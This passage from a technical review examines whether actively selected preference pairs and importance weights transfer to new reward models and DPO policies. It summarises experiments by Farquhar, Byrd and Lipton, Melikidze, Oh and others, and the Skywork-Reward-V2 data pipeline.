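The experiments also used small pools. Jelenić and colleagues labeled 1,500 examples, between 7.5% and 28% of each pool, and Hu and colleagues labeled 500, at least a quarter of each pool. As a selector works through a small pool, it runs out of unusual examples, and its dataset becomes more like those chosen by other selectors. Developers of language models can always generate new responses, so they may label only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. Their selections could stay as dependent on the selector as the early batches in these experiments, when entropy transferred worst.

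In these studies, the model trained on the selected data also performs the same task as the model that selected it. This is reasonably similar to training a reward model on another reward model's selections, but not to training a policy on them with DPO. Developers care about the quality of the policy's responses, which can get worse even as the policy gets better at ranking test pairs. Even a reward model may have to score responses from policies newer than the pool, whereas these classifiers were tested on texts much like those in their pools.

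The active learning studies all measured accuracy on separate test data that no selector had chosen. None used the selected examples to estimate a new classifier's accuracy, so the studies provide evidence only about reusing those examples for training.

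## Experiments on importance weighting in neural network training

Most of the classifier experiments trained consumers on the selected examples without weighting them. Collectors who logged their selection probabilities could instead weight each label during training, as they would when estimating a model's accuracy. Van Tulder and Loog got mixed results when they tried this with simple classifiers. Reward models are large neural networks, and in experiments on neural networks, weighting has mostly made no difference or made results slightly worse.

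### The weighted Bradley-Terry loss

The weighted version of the usual reward-model loss is

loss = (1/M) × the sum over m of v_m × [−log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(other))]

where v_m is the LURE weight of the m-th pair or, if the collectors tossed a coin for each pair, one over its selection probability, rescaled so that the weights average 1. DPO takes the same weights, with the implicit reward in place of r.

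At each training step, the gradient pushes a pair's two scores apart with magnitude v_m × (1 − p_m), where v_m is the pair's weight and p_m is the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's choice. As the model learns the pair, 1 − p_m shrinks while v_m stays fixed.

In the earlier pool of 1,000 pairs, the rescaled weights are 2.8 for a labelled easy pair and 0.28 for a hard one. At the start of training, when every gap is near zero, an easy pair therefore exerts ten times the force of a hard one. Once the easy pair's gap reaches 3, its force has dropped to 0.13, about the same as that of a hard pair still at zero. But if the annotator chose the response that the model scores 3 points lower, the force is 2.7, or 19 times that of the hard pair, compared with 1.9 times without weights. Weighted training is thus very sensitive to unusual labels on easy pairs, and preference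 data contain many unusual labels.

### A straight line and a neural network

Farquhar and colleagues trained models with and without weights on the same selected data, so that only the loss differed. Weighting clearly helped in their toy problem, where they fitted a straight line to points from a curve. Their selection rule favoured a small, unusual cluster at one end, and the unweighted line tilted towards it. Even with few labels, the weighted line came close to the one they would have fitted with every label in the pool.

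Importance weighting did not help their Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution over its parameters instead of a single value for each. They started with 10 random images of handwritten digits and added one selected image at a time. After every three additions, they trained separate networks with the raw average, PURE and LURE as the loss. Across 45 runs, the networks trained with the weighted losses, PURE and LURE, had slightly higher test loss and slightly lower accuracy than those trained with the raw average.

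The pattern was similar on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and on a balanced version of the digits. The weights made little difference with Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation to a Bayesian network that needs less computation. These effects were small compared with the variation between runs. They were still surprising, because on the digits the same weights had removed the bias in estimates of a fixed network's loss without making them noisier.

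### Two errors with opposite signs

Farquhar and colleagues explain this by comparing two errors in the training loss. Selecting hard examples makes the average loss higher on the labelled data than on the pool, while overfitting makes it lower because the model has adapted to those examples.

Suppose a network's loss on new images is 0.50. Overfitting alone would lower its loss on the training images to 0.35, but the excess of hard images raises it by 0.15, so the unweighted training loss happens to match the loss on new images. Weighting removes the 0.15 increase and gives a loss of 0.35, which is too low.

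They measured overfitting separately by computing LURE on the training data and subtracting it from the loss on new data. For the straight line, overfitting was small compared with the selection bias, so removing the bias helped. For the network trained on digits, the two errors were about the same size but opposite in sign. They conclude that selection can act as "an ad hoc form of regularization". On FashionMNIST, overfitting was much larger than the selection bias. By this account the weights should not have mattered, yet weighting made the results slightly worse.

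This explanation is incomplete. Adding 0.15 to the loss everywhere would not change the trained network, because training depends on how the loss changes as the parameters change. To act as regularization, selection would have to raise the loss of overfitted solutions more than that of better ones, and comparing the average sizes of the two errors does not test whether it does.

Murray and colleagues tested whether overfitting was what made importance weighting unhelpful, using depth uncertainty networks. These networks make a prediction after each layer and average the predictions. When data are scarce, the average favors shallower, simpler versions of the network, which should reduce overfitting and so allow weighting to help. On nine regression datasets of 308 to 45,730 examples, these networks did overfit less than networks with Monte Carlo dropout, but weighting had almost no effect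 on their test loss.

This counts against the cancellation account, but less than it first appears to. The account predicts that weighting will help only if selection bias is much larger than overfitting, and the paper is inconsistent about which was larger. It reports that overfitting was larger on the three datasets it shows, but elsewhere it relies on selection bias being larger on at least some datasets. If overfitting was larger, both accounts predict that weighting would do little.

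Murray and colleagues also object to the idea that overfitting can cancel a bias. A model's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, and they treat overfitting as a form of variance, which can only add to the error. They think the weights reduce the bias but increase the variance, and that in a flexible network the two changes roughly balance.

Covariate shift theory could explain most of these results without any cancellation. A straight line can't fit a curve everywhere, so the weights determine where its errors fall. But if a network can represent the true relationship, the weights mainly add noise.

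### Weights that fade during training

Weights can also lose their influence as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, this effect had mostly disappeared. For each weighting, they labeled the test images by majority vote over nine runs. On average, 82% of the weightings gave an image the same label. Among runs with the same weighting but different random starts, the figure was 78%.

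Another of their experiments more closely resembles inheriting selected data. They removed many of the images of one class and lowered the weight of the other class by the same factor to compensate. The network still favoured the class with more images, so the weights did not undo the effect of removing examples.

The shape of the loss explains this. Once a network ranks every training pair as the annotators did, it can keep reducing the loss by making all the gaps larger. For a pair with weight v and a large gap g, the force is close to v × e^(−g), which equals e^(−(g − ln v)). Multiplying the weight by ten therefore has the same effect as reducing the gap by 2.3, and even multiplying it by 256 is equivalent to a reduction of only 5.5. Reductions of this size matter a lot when gaps are around 3 but very little when they are around 50.

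*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that when a linear model can separate the training data perfectly, weighted and unweighted training approach the same boundary, the one with the widest margin. The weights change only how fast training approaches it, which is faster when the examples with the smallest margins have the largest weights. Correcting for small-margin selection does roughly the opposite, giving those examples the smallest weights.

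*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) has a similar result for regression. In linear models with more parameters than examples, and in sufficiently wide neural networks, weighted and unweighted training reach the same solution if they start from the same point and run long enough.

Some training choices preserve part of the effect:

- Stopping early preserves it, because the gaps are still small. BERT usually gets three or four passes of fine-tuning. In Byrd and Lipton's test on recognising paraphrases, models with extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle.
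- L2 regularization, which penalises large parameters, also preserves some of it by stopping the gaps from growing indefinitely. But the influence of the weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with how the data were selected. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* adds that the penalty must be strong enough to make the fit to the training data clearly worse.
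- Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, preserved some of the effect in a deeper image network, for reasons that Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

### Reward models after one pass

Developers usually train a reward model for about one pass over the preference pairs, because more passes tend to overfit. After that pass, the model still ranks many training pairs opposite to their labels, and most score gaps are modest, so selection weights would probably change what it learns.

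The networks in the active learning experiments were trained for far longer than one pass over the data. Farquhar and colleagues allowed up to 100 epochs, each covering 1,000 copies of the labelled set, but stopped early when performance on separate data no longer improved. Murray and colleagues took 1,000 steps, each using all the labelled data. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how importance weights would affect a reward model trained for one pass.

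Label noise alone does not keep importance weights effective. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, the weights still had little effect by the end of training, because the network memorised the wrong labels too. A reward model could also memorise wrong labels if each pair has one label and each response appears in only one pair.

A reward model cannot fit every label if two annotators disagree about the same pair, or if their choices form a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C and C to A), because no set of scores agrees with all the labels. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear models, importance weights affect the final solution on the part of the data that the model cannot separate.

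Even then, selection weights may not matter. They depend on the pair and not on its label, so if two annotators disagree about a pair and the collectors bought both labels together, the labels get the same weight. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately would then predict 50% whatever the weight. Weights do matter when preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A model that gives each response a single score cannot reproduce all three preferences, so the weights determine which one it fits best.

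With one pass, weights would thus probably have an effect, though not necessarily a good one. In the pool of 1,000 pairs, the weighted model would depend heavily on the 40 easy labels. That dependence would be worthwhile if the model had to trade errors on easy pairs against errors on hard ones, but not if it already ranked most easy pairs correctly.

### Weighted losses for preference data

Recent work does weight reward-model and DPO losses, but for other purposes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address the drift of a policy during training. Its responses come to differ from those on which the reward model was trained, and the reward model becomes less accurate on them. They pause the policy's training, retrain the reward model on the original labels with new weights, and then continue. The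 weight of a pair is

[current policy's probability of A × its probability of B] / [original policy's probability of A × its probability of B]

so pairs that the current policy would be likely to write count for more. They also change the penalty for drifting, measuring drift from the policy at the last pause instead of from the original one.

The table gives the share of responses that beat a reference response, as judged by a large reward model that also supplied the training labels. Weighted DPO, a 2024 method, multiplies each pair's loss by the current policy's probabilities of the two responses, without dividing by the original policy's probabilities.

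| Task and model | DPO | Weighted DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | With reweighted reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
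| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The full method improved on standard reinforcement learning in all six settings, but the weights probably contributed little to the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying wildly, so a pair that had become a million times less likely under the current policy lost only about 1.4% of its weight. In a separate experiment with Pythia 1B, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, and changing only the drift penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining of the reward model and 71.7% with two. Each figure comes from a single run.

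Weighted DPO beat ordinary DPO in three of the four summary settings and lost in both chat settings. Only the first row averages several runs, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

*CausalRM* estimates the probability that a user gives feedback on a response and weights the training loss to correct for users choosing which responses to rate. It reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks. The method also corrects for errors in the feedback, so these figures do not isolate the benefit of weighting.

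*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies signals such as whether a user copies an answer. Because a user may like an answer without copying it, Wang, Yang and colleagues estimate both the user's preference and the chance that the user would act on it. They simulate missing feedback by hiding labels in three public preference datasets, with the chance of feedback depending on the true preference.

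That dependence makes this problem different from uncertainty-based selection. If satisfied users respond more often than dissatisfied ones, the observed feedback is a biased measure of how people judge a given response, and even a perfectly flexible model will learn the wrong preferences without a correction. When a selector chooses pairs before anyone labels them, the labels remain accurate for each pair. Correcting for missing feedback could therefore be essential even if correcting for active selection didn't help.

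*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also weights the Bradley-Terry loss and reports benefits on human preference data. Its weights are meant for training specialised reward models from a mixture of sources, so they do not restore a pool's original proportions.

No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model or a DPO policy on uncertainty-selected preference pairs both with and without selection weights. Collectors who logged their selection probabilities could easily run this test by training one new model with the weights and another without them, then comparing the two on randomly chosen pairs.

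Until someone runs that experiment, unweighted training is the better default. A developer who suspects that the new model performs poorly on easy pairs could weaken the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, as Shimodaira proposed in 2000. In the pool of 1,000, taking the square root of the weights would give easy pairs 56% of the training loss, compared with 29% without weights and 80% with full weights. The effective sample size would be 103, compared with 61 with full weights. The developer could choose the power by comparing the resulting models on a small random sample of labelled pairs.

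## Experiments with actively selected preference data

In most studies that collect preference pairs actively, the model that selects the pairs is also trained on them, so the results show whether selection helped that model but not whether the data would suit another. In one of the few experiments that address this question, Melikidze and colleagues trained new models that had played no part in the selection.

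### A 4-billion-parameter selector and 8-billion-parameter consumers

The experiments started with about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Thirty open-weight models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, answered every prompt. The selector worked through the prompts in batches of 64 and chose two of the 30 responses to each prompt. An AI judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rated responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the response in each pair with the higher average rating became the preferred one. The selector then trained on the labels collected so far and moved on to the next batch.

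The selector consisted of 20 small networks that took as input the internal representations of a frozen reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B. The average of their 20 scores was the estimated quality of a response, and the standard deviation was the uncertainty. Both consumers started from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a model fine-tuned on example responses but not on preferences. The researchers trained one consumer as a reward model and tested it on the benchmark RewardBench 2. They trained the other as a policy with DPO and tested it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and open-ended requests.

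The selector and the consumers therefore came from different model families, and the consumers were twice as large. The selector's frozen part had also already been trained on a lot of preference data, while the consumers had not been trained on any. This is at least as big a change as the one from BERT to ELECTRA, which caused problems in the classifier experiments.

The experiment has no run in which the 8-billion-parameter model selected its own data. It can still show whether selected pairs beat random ones for a new model, which is the test of reuse for training. But when a selection method fails, the results can't show whether it failed because the model changed or would have failed anyway.

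### Selecting for uncertainty alone

InfoMax is the method closest to pure uncertainty-based selection. For each possible pair of responses, it calculates a high and a low estimate of the probability that one response beats the other, by shifting both scores in favour of that response and then against it. It then chooses the pair with the largest gap between the two estimates.

Suppose these shifts can change the gap between two scores by 1 in either direction. The probability then ranges from 27% to 73% if the estimated gap is zero, but only from 88% to 98% if it is 3. InfoMax therefore favours small gaps as well as disagreement within the ensemble.

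The table shows how much each consumer improved on the starting model, using UltraFeedback's prompts and three other prompt collections. The policy figures are averages over the four benchmarks.

| Prompts | Reward model, random pairs | Reward model, InfoMax | DPO policy, random pairs | DPO policy, InfoMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.278 | 0.297 | 0.046 | 0.016 |
| Skywork | 0.223 | 0.244 | 0.033 | 0.012 |
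| UltraFeedback and Skywork | 0.269 | 0.300 | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.360 | 0.306 | 0.052 | 0.020 |
| Average | 0.283 | 0.287 | 0.043 | 0.016 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 and below 0.008 on the policy benchmarks as noise. By that standard, there was no clear difference between InfoMax and random selection for the reward model on UltraFeedback's prompts. InfoMax was slightly ahead on two other prompt collections and well behind on the fourth, so on average it did about as well as random selection. For the policy, InfoMax was clearly worse than random selection on all four collections.

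Some of this may be due to how the selector measured uncertainty. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that reward models can give different scores while agreeing about every preference. The standard deviation of a response's score across models can therefore be high even when the models agree on which responses are better. Melikidze and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the scores towards zero, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

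Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by training a model to predict the preference between two responses directly. They sent the pairs with the most epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can remove, to a stronger AI judge. This gave more accurate preferences than sending the same number of random pairs. A good uncertainty measure can help find pairs that a reward model is likely to get wrong. But the judge's answers replaced the model's predictions during policy training, so they did not test whether those pairs would make good training data for another model.

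### Why near-ties may teach a policy little

Methods that selected for large differences in quality did much better. DeltaUCB chooses the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the probability that one response beats the other. In the example above, it would choose the pair with a gap of 3 (98%) over the tied pair (73%), whereas InfoMax would choose the tied pair. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random score for each response from within its range of uncertainty and takes the response with the highest score. It then redraws the scores and takes the response with the lowest.

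The table compares these with other methods on UltraFeedback's prompts, in order of the average gap between the judge's ratings of the two responses.

| Method | Responses it pairs | Average gap in ratings | Reward model gain | DPO policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its most dangerous rival | 0.18 | 0.230 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | Two that each could be the best | 0.27 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
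| InfoMax | The two with the most uncertain comparison | 0.51 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Random | Any two | 0.96 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| DeltaQwen | Always one from Qwen3 0.6B and one from Qwen3 32B | 1.63 | 0.100 | 0.137 |
| DeltaUCB | The two with the largest plausible gap | 2.59 | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst | 2.78 | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, after rating every one | 3.32 | 0.318 | 0.111 |

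The four methods with average gaps above 1.6 all improved the policy by more than 0.1, while the others improved it by less than 0.05. The quality of the preferred response does not explain this difference. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB had better preferred responses than DeltaUCB or DRTS, but paired them with responses that were almost as good.

Earlier work had suggested that the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses matters more than their absolute quality. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested this by training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs in which even the preferred response came from a small model. With preferred responses from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, the policy scored 0.4 points higher on average than one trained on the original Tülu 3 preference data, whose preferred responses were much better. Preferred responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved the policy's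 score on a mathematics benchmark by 5.5 points, although that model was worse at mathematics than the policy.

Label noise is one reason near-ties may be less useful. At the start of DPO, every implicit reward gap is zero, so each label pushes the policy towards the preferred response with equal strength. If 60% of labels favour the better response, most of the pushes cancel out, and the net push is 20% of what it would be if all the labels agreed, compared with 90% when 95% of labels favour it. AI judges also make mistakes, and the one used here agreed with UltraFeedback's original labels on only 77% of pairs.

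A policy would learn little from a near-tie even if the labels were perfect. A 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.4, and a 95% preference to a gap of 2.9, so a policy that has learned a near-tie correctly should favour one response only slightly more than before. This is consistent with the earlier result that labels on close pairs carry more information about a reward model's parameters, because that information helps to estimate the size of a gap. A reward model needs such estimates to rank similar responses, while a policy mainly needs to learn which kinds of response to avoid.

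The reward model results are consistent with this explanation, since large gaps were neither necessary nor sufficient for a good reward model. InfoMax did reasonably well with small gaps, and DeltaQwen produced the worst reward model despite producing the best policy. Melikidze and colleagues attribute DeltaQwen's failure to a lack of variety. A reward model trained only on comparisons between the same two Qwen models can learn to recognise the larger one instead of learning what makes a response good.

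Large-gap selection also depends on having poor responses to choose from. With only the 15 largest models in the pool, DRTS improved the policy by 0.017, compared with 0.112 with the full pool. With the five largest and five smallest models, it improved the policy by 0.090.

### Tuning and repeated runs

The gains from large-gap selection are probably somewhat smaller than the main results suggest. For each active method, the researchers searched over three of the selector's settings and chose the values that gave the best benchmark results, separately for reward models and policies. Random selection had no such settings, so it could not benefit from a lucky choice.

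DeltaUCB's gains of 0.339 for the reward model and 0.120 for the policy came from selectors with different settings, found in separate searches, so they do not show that one dataset served both equally well. InfoMax was the only active method for which the same settings were best for both.

The researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds for the two large-gap methods. The average policy gains were 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the 0.046 from random pairs. But the average reward model gains fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from random pairs. The repeated runs may have used the same settings for both consumers, which would explain the large drop in reward model gains.

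However, DeltaUCB produced a better reward model than random selection on all four prompt collections, by 0.023 to 0.061, though each result comes from a single run. The benefit is therefore well supported for DPO policies but uncertain for reward models.

Active selection could greatly reduce the number of labels needed to train policies. DPO policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the large-gap methods beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match one trained on the whole original dataset.

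### The same data with a different training method

A later developer might change the training method as well as the model. Melikidze and colleagues tested this by training policies on the UltraFeedback prompts with two alternatives to DPO, IPO and SimPO. IPO trains the policy toward a fixed gap between the two responses instead of widening it indefinitely. SimPO drops the reference policy and adjusts for response length. The figures are average gains over the same four benchmarks.

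| Selection method | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |

Most of the advantage of large gaps disappeared when IPO or SimPO replaced DPO. DRTS beat random selection by 0.081 with DPO, but by only 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. DeltaUCB's lead fell from 0.074 with DPO to 0.003 with IPO and 0.009 with SimPO. Across training runs with different seeds, the standard deviation was 0.011 for IPO and 0.015 for SimPO, so of these four smaller leads, only that of DRTS with IPO is unlikely to be noise. DeltaQwen was the best method with DPO but did worse than random selection with both IPO and SimPO.

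Training with IPO on pairs selected by InfoMax reduced the policy's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark from 75.8% to 0.1%, and its performance on instruction following and open-ended requests also collapsed. Random pairs caused no such collapse with IPO. This result comes from a single run, so it may overstate the usual risk, but InfoMax also produced almost no improvement with SimPO.

Melikidze and colleagues conclude that their approach produces data that suit any training algorithm. This is fair in the sense that DRTS never did worse than random selection, but someone who chose DRTS for its results with DPO would have gained much less after switching to SimPO.

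The averages also depend heavily on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark of open-ended requests, where gains were often several times larger than on the other three benchmarks. Random pairs with SimPO have a higher average than every DPO result in the table, but without AlpacaEval 2 they improved the policy by 0.057 on average, compared with 0.083 for DRTS with DPO.

### Random selection during online training

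Oh and colleagues tested a large-margin method in online DPO and found no consistent benefit. In online DPO, the policy keeps generating new responses and learning from labels on them. The method followed Muldrew and colleagues in choosing high-entropy prompts and then the response pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps. The same policy selected the data and trained on it, so the study measures the benefit of selection without transfer to another model.

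The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B as policies with DPO. The prompts were about harmlessness, helpfulness or general instructions, and the labels came from a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork-Reward-V2), one specialised in safety (Beaver-7B) or a member of the GPT-5 family. The researchers ran each setting with three seeds and measured how often the judge preferred the policy's responses after training to those from before, and how much the policy's accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks.

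| Judge | Settings | Higher win rate with random pairs | Higher win rate with active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 settings. Many of the differences are within the variation between seeds, but random selection won in all six settings with the GPT-5 judges, by 3 to 19 percentage points.

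Active selection sometimes prevented a policy from collapsing. When Gemma-2B learned harmlessness from random pairs, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. In one extreme collapse with Beaver, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from about 200 characters to nothing, while its win rate rose above 70%.

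Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection might help stabilise fragile models, but under the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B's accuracy on general instructions fell by more than 9 points with either active or random selection. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on general instructions with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. Across all settings, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points six times with random selection and three times with active selection. Results varied so much between seeds that a single bad run could account for most of these drops.

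Each cycle of collecting labels and updating the policy also took 20.2 times as long with active selection, at 181 seconds instead of 9. Most of that time goes to generating and scoring extra responses. The slowdown is serious when an automatic judge supplies the labels, but it would matter much less if each label required an expert's time.

These results seem to conflict with the success of large-gap selection in the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, but the response pools were very different. Oh and colleagues drew all the responses to a prompt from one policy, so few of them were likely to be much worse than the rest. DRTS also lost most of its benefit when it could choose only from 15 large models. And a large implicit reward gap is only the policy's estimate, which may not reflect a real difference in quality.

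Oh and colleagues did not test small-margin selection or methods that seek variety, and none of their policies had more than 7 billion parameters. They acknowledge that much larger models could behave differently.

### Difficult pairs for different models

Reuse would be safer if the pairs that one model finds difficult were also difficult for others. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* by recording when each of 300 test pairs was learned during DPO. They counted a pair as learned once the implicit reward gap in favour of the preferred response stayed above 0.4. They trained four models ten times each, using a different subset of the data every time.

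A model learned the test pairs in a similar order from run to run, so difficulty does not depend only on random variation or on which other pairs were in the training set. Gao and colleagues also describe the order as consistent across models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters, but elsewhere in the paper they limit the claim to runs of the same model. The correlations they quote, of about 0.93, compare two measures of difficulty within each model, so they are not evidence that the order is consistent across models.

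The same study found that difficult pairs can be harmful. The researchers trained models on half of a dataset, measured their loss on the other half, and treated the pairs with the highest loss as difficult. For four models and two datasets, DPO worked better when it used only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs. Mislabelling did not seem to be the main cause, because reversing the labels on the hardest 40% didn't help.

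Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. This suggests that a large model might learn well from pairs that were difficult for a smaller selector, but a small model trained on the pairs that were hardest for a larger selector might do worse than one trained on random pairs.

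Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about difficult pairs. They calculated the implicit reward gap of every pair in four labelled datasets with a DPO-trained model, kept the 10% with the smallest gaps, and trained different models on them. These subsets beat those from five other selection methods, for both reward models and DPO policies, and beat the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases. The method still worked when a different model calculated the gaps, which is encouraging for reuse.

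Qi and colleagues subtract the rejected response's score from the preferred one's and keep the pairs with the lowest results, so the "smallest" gaps include large negative ones, not just those close to zero. If the selector ranks 25% of pairs wrongly, the lowest 10% will all be pairs it ranked wrongly, with no near-ties. In their mathematical argument for small gaps, they assume that no gap is negative.

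Finding those mistakes requires already having the labels, so this method can reduce training costs but not labelling costs. The good results therefore do not show that near-ties chosen without labels transfer well. They fit the theoretical argument that a new model may need pairs that the selector confidently ranks wrong, which small-margin selection would miss.

Gao and colleagues' measure of loss increases as this signed gap falls, so one study removes the kind of pair that the other keeps. Both used versions of UltraFeedback. The studies may disagree because Gao and colleagues measured difficulty with models trained on the same dataset, while Qi and colleagues used models already trained on other preference data. A pair with high loss under a model trained on similar labels may be an oddity, while one with high loss under an outside model may contain something useful that the model's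 training lacked. Testing both rules with the same models selecting the data and the same models training on it would show whether this explanation is right.

*Less is More* found that even strong reward models can disagree about which pairs are ambiguous. The model that selects the pairs and a model that later uses them may therefore agree about many pairs, but whoever collects the data can't assume that the two models will agree about the pairs that most affect training.

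### Studies in which the selector is the consumer

Most comparisons with random selection do not test transfer at all, as the following examples show.

| Study | Selector | Consumer | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* | Ensemble of reward models | The same ensemble | Yes |
| Melo and colleagues | Ensemble using a language model's features | The same ensemble | Yes |
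| Muldrew and colleagues | Policy in training | The same policy | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward model using a language model's features | The same reward model | Yes |
| *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* | Reward model for control tasks | The same reward model | Yes |
| *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | Linear reward model using Gemma 2 2B's features | The same reward model | Yes |
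| Oh and colleagues | Policy in training | The same policy | Yes |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Ensemble using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model | New reward models and policies based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Yes |

Some of these studies needed far fewer labels with active selection. Melo and colleagues needed 33% to 68% fewer on two datasets of human preferences when they combined uncertainty with a bonus for unfamiliar prompts. But in the 2017 study, ensemble disagreement alone did worse than random queries on some of the simulated robots and Atari games.

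*Subspace Inference* also uses its reward models to train new policies for control tasks. These policies learn from the reward model's scores and never train on the selected pairs. If the reward model is good enough, they can do well even if the pairs would have been a poor training set for a different reward model.

*Towards Optimality* provides the clearest test of small-margin selection in isolation. The researchers kept Gemma 2 2B frozen and trained only a linear reward model on its features, adding 50 labels at a time from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Over 50 runs, small-margin selection started slowly but eventually became about as accurate as the best method. That method scores each pair by the uncertainty in its estimated gap minus the size of the gap, so it favors near-ties only when their gap is still uncertain.

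Small-margin selection did much worse on an artificial dataset with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. The hard pairs all differed in nearly the same way, so labels on them provided little information about the rest. The selector kept choosing them, and many of the easy pairs remained uncertain even after thousands of labels. All the other methods, including random selection, confidently identified the correct preference for more pairs. A consumer reusing the small-margin data would have the same gaps in coverage.

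Extending these studies to test transfer would require few new labels. Researchers who have run active learning with two reward models already have two selected datasets. They could train each model on the other's data and compare the results with those from training on random pairs. Lowell and colleagues did this for text classifiers in 2018.

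## Preference datasets and leaderboards in use

Outside research on active learning, developers already train models on preference data that earlier models helped to choose. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built eight reward models from public preference data, using successive reward models to find the pairs that needed checking. Melikidze and colleagues used one of the eight, kept frozen, as the core of their selector.

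### Eight rounds of retrieving errors

The researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. All the pairs already had labels, but people had supplied at most about a million of them, so the question was which labels to check. The first stage consisted of eight rounds of this loop:

1. Train a Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs that language models have labelled.
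2. Run it on a separate set of pairs that people have verified, and record p, the probability it gives to the response people preferred.
3. For each verified pair, retrieve the k most similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Similarity depends on the conversation and on a generated description of the task, including its category and how controversial it is.
4. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their instructions as examples, and add the results to the training data.

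The number k is 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8(1 − p) rounded up. A verified pair that the model ranks wrongly therefore adds eight others, whether p is 0.45 or 0.05. A pair that it ranks correctly adds four at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9. If the model ranks 700 of 1,000 verified pairs correctly, with p = 0.8 on each of those, the 700 add 1,400 pairs and the 300 errors add 2,400, counting duplicates.

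This rule can find pairs that small-margin selection misses. A verified pair with p = 0.05 shows a confident mistake, and the retrieval step searches for similar ones. But the rule can find only mistakes that resemble one already in the verified set.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also had annotators prioritise objective, uncontroversial pairs and discard those they could not decide. The first stage therefore favours pairs that are difficult for the model but clear to people. The less noisy labels should help reuse, but a later reward model will have few examples from which to learn that opinion on some pairs is split, for example 60 to 40.

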